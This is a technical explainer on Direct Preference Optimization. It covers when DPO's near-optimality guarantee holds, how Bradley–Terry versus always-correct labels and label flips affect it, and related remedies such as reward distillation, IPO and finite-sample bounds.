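# When DPO reaches a near-optimal policy: the guarantee for noise-free preference data and what label noise does to it

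## DPO, the gold reward and three meanings of noise-free data

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to steer a trained text predictor towards answers that people prefer. DPO needs only one supervised training run on a fixed dataset. Under stated assumptions, that run produces the policy that RLHF is meant to find, which is the best one for the reward behind the judgments. Researchers often shorten this guarantee to "with enough noise-free data, DPO is near-optimal". But "noise-free" and "near-optimal" each have more than one meaning in the literature, and the claim is true for only some of them.

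### Prompts, policies and the gold reward

A prompt x is the text a model receives, and a response y is the whole text it returns. A language model is a policy π that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response to a prompt. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, treat the full response as a single action, so the policy makes one choice per prompt from a finite but enormous set of responses. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a response y_w labeled the winner and a response y_l labeled the loser. The subscripts record only the labels, so y_w may not be the better response.

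Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. The trained policy should stay close to it, and the measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy moves probability onto responses that the reference rarely produces. If the trained policy always gives the same response, and the reference gives that response 10% of the time, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. The divergence is an average over the trained policy's responses, so estimating it requires fresh samples from that policy, as Song and colleagues stress.

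The gold reward, r*(x,y), is a score treated as the true quality of a response. Nobody can observe such a function for human preferences, so experimenters substitute one they can compute. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons and later scored the results of training on them. Experimenters can then check every label against the gold direction, which is the order in which the gold reward ranks the two responses. The gold model has errors of its own, so these experiments measure fidelity to that model and only indirectly to human preferences.

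### The two-stage method and the loss that replaces it

Learning a reward from comparisons takes an assumption about how rewards produce labels. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability p of preferring one to the other. Equal rewards give a probability of 1/2, and a large difference gives near certainty. The log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the reward difference.

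RLHF uses this model in its first stage. Developers fit a reward model, a network that outputs one number per response, so that the logistic function of its score differences predicts the recorded labels as well as possible. In the second stage they train the policy to maximize the regularized objective, with the fitted reward standing in for the unknown gold reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

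The weight β controls how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference policy. As β goes to zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, and as β grows, it approaches the reference policy. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is still accurate and preserves some variety in the answers. This second stage takes the most compute because, throughout training, the model has to generate text, the reward model has to score it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), has to turn the scores into updates.

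DPO skips the separate reward model and the generation. It minimizes the following loss over the dataset of pairs D:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Each log-ratio compares the trained policy π_θ with the reference on one response. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. Multiplied by β, it is the implicit reward of that response. σ converts the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's into the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the recorded label. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is larger when the label is less probable under the policy. This is the reward-model loss of the first stage, with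 the policy's log-ratios, scaled by β, in place of a reward network.

Before training, the policy and reference are identical, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the labelled winner's implicit reward leads by 1, and rises to 1.31 if it trails by 1. The gradient, which determines the size of each update, is weighted by the probability the policy currently assigns to the opposite label. This weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 when the winner leads by 1, and 0.73 when it trails by 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. But a policy that has learned to rank responses as the gold reward does will give a mislabelled pair more weight than a correctly labelled one with a margin of the same size.

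The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. It also doesn't compute the KL divergence. The reference policy affects the loss only through the probabilities it assigns to responses in the dataset.

### What "noise-free" can mean

If the gold rewards of two responses differ by 1 and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the better response wins with probability σ(1), about 0.73. Roughly 27% of the labels on this pair therefore mark the worse response as preferred. The share is 38% at a reward difference of 0.5, 12% at 2, and below 5% at 3. Bradley–Terry labels like these, with no added error, are one kind of data that authors call clean. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) uses "clean data" to mean an infinite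 supply of such labels, drawn with the true reward.

The share of labels in a dataset that favor the response with the lower gold reward depends on how close the paired responses' rewards are. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled responses to 1,000 prompts from a small model, formed 300 pairs per prompt and scored them with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. When they drew Bradley–Terry labels for these 300,000 pairs, 33.6% favored the lower-scored response.

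Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, chose the share of wrong labels in advance. They divided the reward difference by a temperature before applying the logistic function, and raised the temperature until that share of labels disagreed with the gold reward. On Reddit TL;DR, a task of summarizing forum posts, a temperature of 0.9 gave 20% wrong labels and 1.25 gave 25%. On a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, 0.75 gave 25% and 1.06 gave 30%. A temperature of 1 gives the plain Bradley–Terry model, so data that fit that model perfectly would count by their measure as somewhat more than 20% noisy on Reddit TL;DR and nearly 30% noisy on the Anthropic dataset.

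It would be a mistake to regard those minority labels as dirt. With unlimited data, as Gopalan and colleagues write it, each pair appears with both labels in their true proportions, and its contribution to the DPO loss becomes

$$-\big[\,p^*\log p_\theta+(1-p^*)\log(1-p_\theta)\,\big]$$

where p* is the true preference probability and p_θ is the one that the policy's implicit rewards imply. The expression is smallest when the two are equal. A split of 73 to 27 therefore tells the learner that the rewards differ by 1, and a split of 88 to 12 that they differ by 2. If someone "corrects" the minority labels, the order of the responses survives and the size of the difference is lost.

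Such a correction produces always-correct labels, meaning that the response with the higher gold reward wins in every pair. Many experiments use them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton labelled their comparisons this way after trying sampled labels and getting noisier results. They also noted that these labels leave out the gold model's confidence and so are miscalibrated, and they rescaled their reward models afterwards to compensate. Aouad and colleagues reserve the word "noiseless" for always-correct labels and count Bradley–Terry sampling as noise. The DPO paper's controlled test also used always-correct labels. The task was to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, and the winner was whichever continuation a sentiment classifier rated more positive.

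The missing sizes matter for theory. Two gold rewards can rank all responses identically even if one is ten times as spread out as the other. They generate the same always-correct labels, yet for a given β their regularized objectives have different optimal policies, so no learning method could tell from the labels which policy to aim for. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response always beats another, only an infinite reward difference fits the Bradley–Terry model, and DPO's optimal policy gives the losing response probability zero whatever the weight on the KL term.

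In the remaining usage, "noise-free" means that the flip rate, ε, is zero. Because ε is the probability that an error reverses a label after it has been drawn, what a zero flip rate means depends on how the labels were drawn. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) starts its theory from Bradley–Terry labels and calls the data clean when ε is zero, so its clean data still contain the 27%. Its film-review experiment, however, kept only pairs in which the winner's gold reward was higher by more than 0.1 and then flipped 40% of the labels, so the baseline there is always-correct. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) starts from a noise-free dataset and treats flips ("ε-mislabeled") and Bradley–Terry-style sampling ("ω-uncertain") as two separate kinds of noise added to it.

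The share of labels that go against the gold reward therefore depends on both the flip rate and how the labels were generated before flipping. At a reward difference of 1, a flip rate of 10% raises that share from 26.9% to 31.5% if the original labels came from the Bradley–Terry model, and from zero to 10% if they were always correct. Comparing noise levels between papers requires knowing which baseline each one used.

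The guarantee for DPO assumes that preference labels are sampled from a Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues make this assumption, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues restate the result with the condition that the model fits the preferences perfectly. A flip rate of zero therefore preserves the guarantee only if the labels were Bradley–Terry labels to begin with. Gao, Alon and Metzler write that DPO is near-optimal if the dataset is large enough and the winner has the higher gold reward in every pair. They cite both papers for this claim, but neither supports it, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use a response that always wins as their example of what goes wrong. The error doesn't affect Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiments, which measure how performance changes with the share of wrong labels and don't rely on the guarantee. Always-correct labels can still train good models. With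 such labels in the IMDb test, DPO reached a higher reward than its competitors at every level of KL divergence, although the guarantee doesn't explain that result.

### Two measures of near-optimality

A policy's suboptimality gap, or how far it falls short of the optimum, also depends on how performance is measured. Let π* be the policy that maximizes the regularized objective J, and π̂ the trained policy. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues define the gap as the expected gold reward of π* minus that of π̂. Song and colleagues use J(π*) − J(π̂), where J includes a penalty for distance from the reference policy. This second gap cannot be negative if π̂ is in the class over which π* is optimal. The gap in gold reward can be negative, because π* gives up some reward to stay close to the reference, and a policy that ignores the penalty may collect more.

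A small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a prompt has only two responses, A with gold reward 1 and B with gold reward 0, the reference policy chooses A 10% of the time, and β is 1.

| Policy | Probability of A | Gold reward | KL divergence | Regularized objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Regularized optimum | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
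| Always A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.30 |

Always answering A earns the highest possible gold reward, but it scores worse on the regularized objective than not training at all. The kind of label determines which policy DPO approaches. DPO converges to the regularized optimum when it has unlimited Bradley–Terry labels on this pair, and moves toward always answering A when it has unlimited labels that are always correct.

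The regularized optimum in the table still picks the worse response about three times out of four. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that the optimum favours the worse response whenever the reference policy's log-odds for that response exceed the reward difference divided by β. Here the log-odds are log 9, about 2.2, and the reward difference is 1, so β would have to be below roughly 0.46 for the optimum to favour A. They present this as a gap in the claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent, but they also grant that RLHF's own optimum has the same ordering, as the correct trade-off between reward and divergence. The ordering is therefore a property of the objective that the two methods share, and reversing it would require changing β or the reference policy.

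Experiments often report something simpler than either gap. Gao, Alon and Metzler use a win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained policy's response has a higher gold reward than the reference policy's. Like the gold-reward measure, it ignores the KL divergence, and it also ignores how large each win is. In their IMDb test, Rafailov and colleagues instead plotted gold reward against KL divergence every 100 steps over 22 training runs with different settings, showing how much reward each method obtained at a given distance from the reference policy.

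## The exact result with unlimited data

With unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, the DPO guarantee has a short proof that combines algebra from Rafailov and colleagues with a standard fact about the logistic loss. To illustrate the steps, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with gold rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Each has probability 1/3 under the reference policy, and β is 1.

### The optimal policy and the reward it implies

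For a single prompt, the regularized objective is the average of r*(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. The policy that maximizes it multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the gold reward and then rescales:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalizing term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* shows why no other policy does better:

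$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference policy and the reward, but not on π, so changing π changes only the KL term, which is zero exactly when π equals π*. By the same identity, the suboptimality gap of any other policy on the regularized objective is β times its KL divergence from π*.

In the example, the exponentials of the three rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so Z is 3.70 and the optimal probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. This policy has a gold reward of 1.58 and a KL divergence of 0.27, so its regularized objective is 1.31, compared with 1.0 for the reference policy.

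The formula is older than DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work. Its drawback is that Z(x) sums over every possible response, which is far too many for a language model. DPO avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the gold reward through its own optimal policy:

$$r^*(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

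The implicit reward of the optimal policy is therefore the gold reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In the example the implicit rewards are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, each 1.31 below the gold reward. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels:

$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2|x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\right)$$

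The DPO loss for each recorded label is the negative logarithm of that label's probability, with a trainable policy π_θ in place of the unknown π*.

### Why the loss has its minimum at the optimal policy

So far the algebra shows that π* reproduces the true label probabilities. The guarantee also requires that no other policy does so.

With unlimited data, the expected loss on a pair is at its minimum only when p_θ, the preference probability that the policy implies, equals the true probability p*. The loss that remains is the entropy of the label, which measures how unpredictable it is and which no policy can reduce. Because the logistic function is strictly increasing, equal probabilities mean equal log-odds:

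$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}=r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)$$

The optimal policy satisfies the same equation. Subtracting one version from the other leaves

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_1|x)}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)}$$

If this holds for all pairs, the ratio of π_θ to π* is the same for every response. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the ratio must be 1 and the policies are identical.

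In the example, with the three pairs equally common, the expected loss starts at 0.693 and reaches its minimum of 0.510 at the optimal policy. This remaining loss comes entirely from the randomness of the labels. A training loss well below 0.510 would suggest overfitting.

The proof doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, because π* minimizes the loss on every pair at once. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) infers that DPO's target is not π* by comparing DPO with a loss that draws its pairs from the policy during training. The two losses differ by an entropy term and by a term that vanishes only when the policy matches the one that produced the data. But two losses can differ in value and still have the same minimizer. If 98% of the data in the example compared A with B, the average loss would change but its minimizer would not. The objection does hold when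 the policy class cannot match all the pairs at once, because the frequencies then determine which pairs it matches best.

### What Rafailov and colleagues claim

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. The main theorem in the DPO paper is that every class of equivalent rewards contains a member of the form β log(π/π_ref), and a further proposition is that each class contains only one. Writing rewards in this form therefore excludes no equivalence class, and the paper says that it "allows for the exact recovery of the optimal policy".

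None of this involves a dataset. In its only sentence about learning from data, the paper states that DPO amounts to fitting a Bradley–Terry model in another form and so has properties such as consistency "under suitable assumption of the preference data distribution". Consistency means that the estimate converges to the truth as data accumulate. The paper doesn't spell out the assumption, but it cites Bong and Rinaldo (2021), *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, who study how to rank a large pool of items from pairwise comparisons. They analyse when the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores exist and how large their error is, depending on which items are compared and how lopsided the comparisons are. In their setting, each item has its own score, whereas a neural network shares its parameters among all responses. Applying the result to DPO therefore also requires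 assuming that the network can represent the optimal policy.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy if the Bradley–Terry reward loss has a minimizer, even when real preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Both methods then optimize the reward that best fits the labels, which may not be the gold reward. So "DPO is equivalent to RLHF" is a weaker claim than "DPO finds the best policy for the gold reward", and evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

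### The assumptions and where the proof uses them

| Assumption | Step that needs it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry labels drawn with the gold reward | Equating the log-odds of a label with the gold reward difference | DPO fits some other reward |
| Finite gold rewards and β above zero | The formula for π*, which then gives positive probability to every response the reference can produce | The loss may have no minimizer |
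| A reference policy that gives every response positive probability | Turning the policy back into a reward, which divides by π_ref | Some responses have no implicit reward |
| Realizability | Matching the true probabilities on all pairs at once | The policy has to compromise between pairs |
| Full support of the comparisons | Extending the match from observed pairs to all responses | Many different policies share the minimum |
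| Unlimited data | Replacing the observed shares of labels with the true probabilities | Chance differences distort the target |
| Global minimization | Concluding that training ends at the minimizer | Training may stop somewhere else |

Some of these conditions are stronger than the proof needs. The data don't have to contain every pair, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the responses. If A is compared with B and B with C, the two reward differences add up to the difference between A and C. But if the responses fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, the data cannot determine how the groups compare. As *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) explains, multiplying all the strengths in one group by the same factor then leaves the likelihood unchanged.

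Assuming that training reaches the global minimum is reasonable for a policy with one adjustable score per response, because the DPO loss is convex in those scores and so has no other local minima where training could get stuck. For neural networks, the absence of such minima is not guaranteed.

### The same example with always-correct labels

Now suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C in every comparison. The ranking is the same and the labels contain no errors, but the loss no longer has a finite minimizer, because increasing A's lead over B under the policy always makes the labels more probable.

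For each policy in the following table, the differences in implicit reward are a multiple of the differences in gold reward. A multiplier of 0 gives the reference policy, and a multiplier of 1 gives the regularized optimum.

| Multiplier | Loss, Bradley–Terry labels | Loss, always-correct labels | Probability of A | Gold reward | Regularized objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
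| 1 | 0.510 | 0.251 | 0.665 | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.608 | 0.091 | 0.867 | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 0.033 | 0.950 | 1.95 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 1.298 | 0.004 | 0.993 | 1.99 | 0.94 |
| Limit | Infinite | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.90 |

With Bradley–Terry labels, the loss rises past the optimum because B and C occasionally win, and those wins increase the loss when A's lead is exaggerated. Always-correct labels contain no such wins, so the loss keeps falling as all the probability moves to A. The gold reward rises to 2, but the KL divergence rises to log 3, or about 1.10, so the regularized objective ends at 0.90, which is lower than its value under the reference policy.

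Raising β doesn't prevent this. At β = 10 the true optimum is close to the reference policy, with probabilities of 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301 and an objective of 1.03. DPO trained on always-correct labels still moves towards always answering A, which now has an objective of −8.99. With a larger β, a smaller change in the policy produces the same implicit reward, but the loss still has no finite minimiser.

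Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment. They gave DPO one label for each pair of three actions, consistent with a single ranking, and trained a policy with one score per action for 18,000 steps. Across 10 random seeds and every KL weight they tried, DPO converged to always choosing the top action. In another test, the probability of an action that never won went to zero regardless of the KL weight. They consider this second case much more common in real data, where many responses appear only once.

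More data of the same kind wouldn't help. According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), a finite Bradley–Terry estimate is sure to exist if chains of comparisons connect all the items and each item in a compared pair has beaten the other at least once. Always-correct labels never meet this condition at any sample size, whereas with Bradley–Terry labels the probability of meeting it approaches 1 as comparisons of the same pairs accumulate. For the three responses here, the paper's bound on that probability is about 99% with 50 labels per pair.

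### Small samples that look always-correct

Real preference datasets seldom have 50 labels per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a response which wins 80% of the time can win every comparison in a small sample. With three labels this happens about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and with a single label one response always wins every comparison. The DPO loss then pushes the loser's probability towards zero whatever β is, even though the labels came from a Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards.

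Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze such data in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. They argue that these assumptions are closer to practice than they look, because datasets usually have one or a few labels per pair and models have far more parameters than there are examples. Under these assumptions, the loss approaches its minimum whenever the total probability of the losing responses goes to zero and every winning response keeps some positive probability, however small. The remaining probability can go anywhere, including to responses that never appear in the data. A policy can therefore approach the minimum loss while almost never producing any of the winning responses.

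Fisch and colleagues then show that the training itself causes this drift in a simple bag-of-words model, where a text's probability depends only on how often each word occurs in it. They prove that DPO steadily lowers an upper bound on the winner's probability and moves probability towards texts that repeat the word most over-represented in the winner relative to the loser.

Suppose the vocabulary has four words, and the preference pair has "very good film" as the winner and "very bad film" as the loser. Every three-word text starts with a probability of 1/64, or 0.016. Raising the log-weight of "good" by 2 and lowering that of "bad" by 2 gives the winner an implicit reward lead of 4 at β = 1, which reduces the loss to 0.018. The winner's probability is then 0.009, about half its starting value, while "good good good" has a probability of 0.47. The loss falls throughout the change, but the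 winner's probability first rises, reaching 0.021 at the halfway point, and later falls.

### Early stopping

Nobody trains to an infinite limit, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early can curb the overfitting. In the three-response example, it could even work perfectly. If the policy has one score per response, gradient descent on the always-correct labels moves along exactly the policies in the table, because the example is symmetric around B. Each of these policies is also the regularized optimum for some smaller β. A multiplier of 2 corresponds to β = 1/2, and a multiplier of 5 to β = 1/5. Further training therefore amounts to lowering β, and a run that stopped at a multiplier of 1 would end at the right policy.

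This may help explain why DPO did well in the IMDb test even though the labels were always correct. Policies were scored every 100 steps, so good intermediate policies counted in DPO's favour.

The labels alone don't show when to stop training. The loss on always-correct labels passes through 0.251 at the optimum, but nothing in the loss curve distinguishes that point. If the gold rewards were 20, 10 and 0, the labels would be identical, but the right stopping point would be a multiplier of 10 on the table's scale. Finding it takes outside information, such as gold-reward scores on fresh responses. Fisch and colleagues add that no single stopping time suits a whole dataset. In their bag-of-words model, the winner's probability degrades faster when the two texts are similar, so a run that stops in time for those pairs will underfit pairs with larger differences.

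Their experiments also suggest that ordinary training stays well short of the degenerate limit. On a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, a DPO model beat the model it started from in 64.2% of comparisons and lost 34.8%. A policy that had moved its probability onto nonsense would not win that often. In theory, the loss pushes the policy toward the limit, but how far it gets in a given run depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the model.

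### Bringing back a reward model

The same problem arises for the reward model in RLHF when one response always wins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty in the second stage can still balance them. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Fisch and colleagues restore it through distillation. They first train a reward model r, and then train the policy so that the differences between its implicit rewards, written r̂_θ, match those of r. The loss on a pair is the squared error

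$$\Big(\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

They prove that the minimizer over all policies maximizes the regularized objective for any β above zero, provided that r is the gold reward, its values are finite, and both the reference policy and the pairs cover all possible responses. The theorem needs no Bradley–Terry assumption, because the method takes the size of each reward difference directly from r. In the three-response example, the target differences would be 1, 1 and 2, and the method would recover the optimum exactly.

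In practice, r has to be learned from the same labels. A reward model trained on always-correct labels has finite scores, but their scale depends on training length and regularization strength. If its reward differences were three times too large, the distilled policy would be the one in the table with a multiplier of 3. Distillation therefore prevents infinite implicit rewards but doesn't recover the information missing from always-correct labels.

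Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version, which allows for errors in the reward model by optimizing against the worst case among several plausible rewards. It adds a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π), which grows without limit as the policy's probability of any response that the reference produces approaches zero. In a simplified analysis of a single pair, adding this penalty to DPO gives the loss a finite optimum.

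Their main test varied how often the longer summary won in a summarization task. Distillation beat DPO significantly when longer summaries won half the time or less, and an ensemble of reward models generally did best there. On the Anthropic data, which they had not skewed in this way, the ensemble's win rate against the starting model was 65.8%, only slightly above DPO's 64.2%. Plain DPO with the pessimistic penalty did no better than the distillation methods. The practical gain therefore seems to come mostly from having an explicit reward model, and mostly on skewed data.

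### IPO and its limits

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues respond to the problem by changing the objective. They show that, under the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and DPO both maximize the average log-odds of beating a response from the data, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the log-odds by 2.3, slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. A response that always wins therefore has infinite log-odds, which no KL penalty can offset.

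Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximizes the win probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. Its loss on a labelled pair is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where the DPO loss always rewards a larger lead for the winner, this one penalizes any lead beyond 1/(2β). A larger β sets a smaller target and keeps the policy nearer the reference. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, describe this as the property that the empirical DPO loss lacks.

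On the three responses with always-correct labels and β = 1, IPO settles at probabilities of 0.448, 0.321 and 0.230. This gives a regularized objective of 1.18, above DPO's eventual 0.90. With unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, DPO does better, reaching the optimum of 1.31 while IPO reaches 1.12. IPO misses this optimum because it maximizes a win rate instead of the gold reward, and its β works on a different scale. Setting IPO's β to about 0.20 would make its solution match the optimum for Bradley–Terry labels, but only because the three gold rewards are evenly spaced. In general, differences in win rate are not proportional to differences in reward, and no single β can correct for that.

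Fisch and colleagues found an odd consequence of IPO's fixed target. Suppose the data contain only A beating B and B beating C. At β = 1, IPO gives each winner a lead of 1/2 in log-ratio, which puts A ahead of C by 1. Adding the observation that A beats C reduces A's lead over C to 2/3, even though it is further evidence for A, because the loss now pulls that pair towards a lead of 1/2 as well. In their small tests, DPO with the pessimistic penalty hardly changed when they added the third comparison.

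Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, raise a broader objection to both DPO and IPO. Multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same number leaves either loss unchanged, so each loss controls only the ratio between them. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a third of the probability each, and the data compare only A and B, with A always winning. At β = 1, IPO fixes the ratio of A to B at 1.65 but does not determine the probability of C. With the same loss, C could keep its third, for a KL divergence of 0.02 from the reference policy, or take 90%, for a divergence of 0.71. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the KL regularization fails whenever the data impose too few constraints, which they think is almost always the case. They add a term that rewards the policy for assigning high probability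 to the reference model's own training data.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution, assuming that the data cover exactly the responses the reference policy can produce. Their appendix gives a three-action example with infinitely many solutions when one action is missing from the data. IPO removes the infinite rewards, but it needs the same coverage of responses as DPO.

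## Finite-sample bounds for clean data

With a finite number of preference pairs, n, random variation in the labels moves DPO's minimizer away from the regularized optimum. Finite-sample bounds give an upper limit on this distance that holds with a stated probability, because the dataset may be unrepresentative. Solving such a bound for n gives a number of pairs sufficient for a chosen accuracy. In these theorems, clean data means Bradley–Terry labels with a flip rate of zero.

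The simplest case has one prompt, two responses and one unknown, the difference between their gold rewards. If annotators label this pair n times, DPO estimates the difference by the log-odds of the better response's observed share of wins. The standard error of that estimate is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the better response wins. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 510 labels if the true difference is 1, about 5,700 if it is 4, and about 298,000 if it is 8. At a difference of 8, the worse response wins only about once in 3,000 comparisons, and only those rare wins provide evidence that the difference is 8 rather than 10 or 20.

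Estimating each difference separately is infeasible because a language model can produce so many responses. The theory therefore assumes that responses share features, so a label on one pair also carries information about others.

### Parameter error in log-linear policies

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues describe each response by a vector φ(x,y) of d features. A log-linear policy gives the response a score θ·φ(x,y) and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score, so d is also the number of parameters in θ. The reference policy generates both responses in each pair, and the optimal policy belongs to the class, with parameters θ*. Their theorem for the trained parameters θ̂, with the flip rate set to zero, is

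$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\hat\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\gamma\beta}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;+\;C'B\sqrt{\lambda}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. C and C′ are constants, and B is the largest length that θ may have. The matrix Σ̂ records how much the features of paired responses differ in the data, so the norm on the left gives most weight to errors in directions that the data tested well. If the pairs vary in every direction, λ can be zero and the last term disappears.

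The main term comes from comparing the slope of the loss with its curvature. The slope at θ* is zero with unlimited data, but with n pairs it is an average of n random errors, each the difference between a label and its true probability, multiplied by β and by a feature difference. Its size is about β√(d/n), where the factor d appears because the errors can shift the estimate in d independent directions. The distance from θ* to the minimizer is roughly the slope divided by the curvature. Since the curvature is at least γβ², this distance is at most about √(d/n)/(γβ).

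The constant γ is the smallest slope that the logistic function can have on any pair, under any policy in the class. If scores lie between −α₀ and α₀, the difference between two implicit rewards can reach 4βα₀, and

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{4\beta\alpha_0}+e^{-4\beta\alpha_0}}$$

The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4. When implicit rewards are far apart, the function is almost flat, so policies with quite different parameters predict nearly the same labels.

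### From parameters to gold reward

A parameter error matters only if it changes which responses the policy produces. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues use a condition number, κ, to relate the error to its effect on the policy. For each direction in feature space, they divide the variance of the features under a policy by their variance under the reference policy, and κ is the largest such ratio over all directions and all policies in the class. Suppose the variance in humour is 100 times as large under some policy as under the reference policy. Then κ is at least 100, and a small error in the weight on humour that is hard to detect in the reference policy's responses could have a large effect on the other policy's responses. If a feature never varies under the reference policy, κ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

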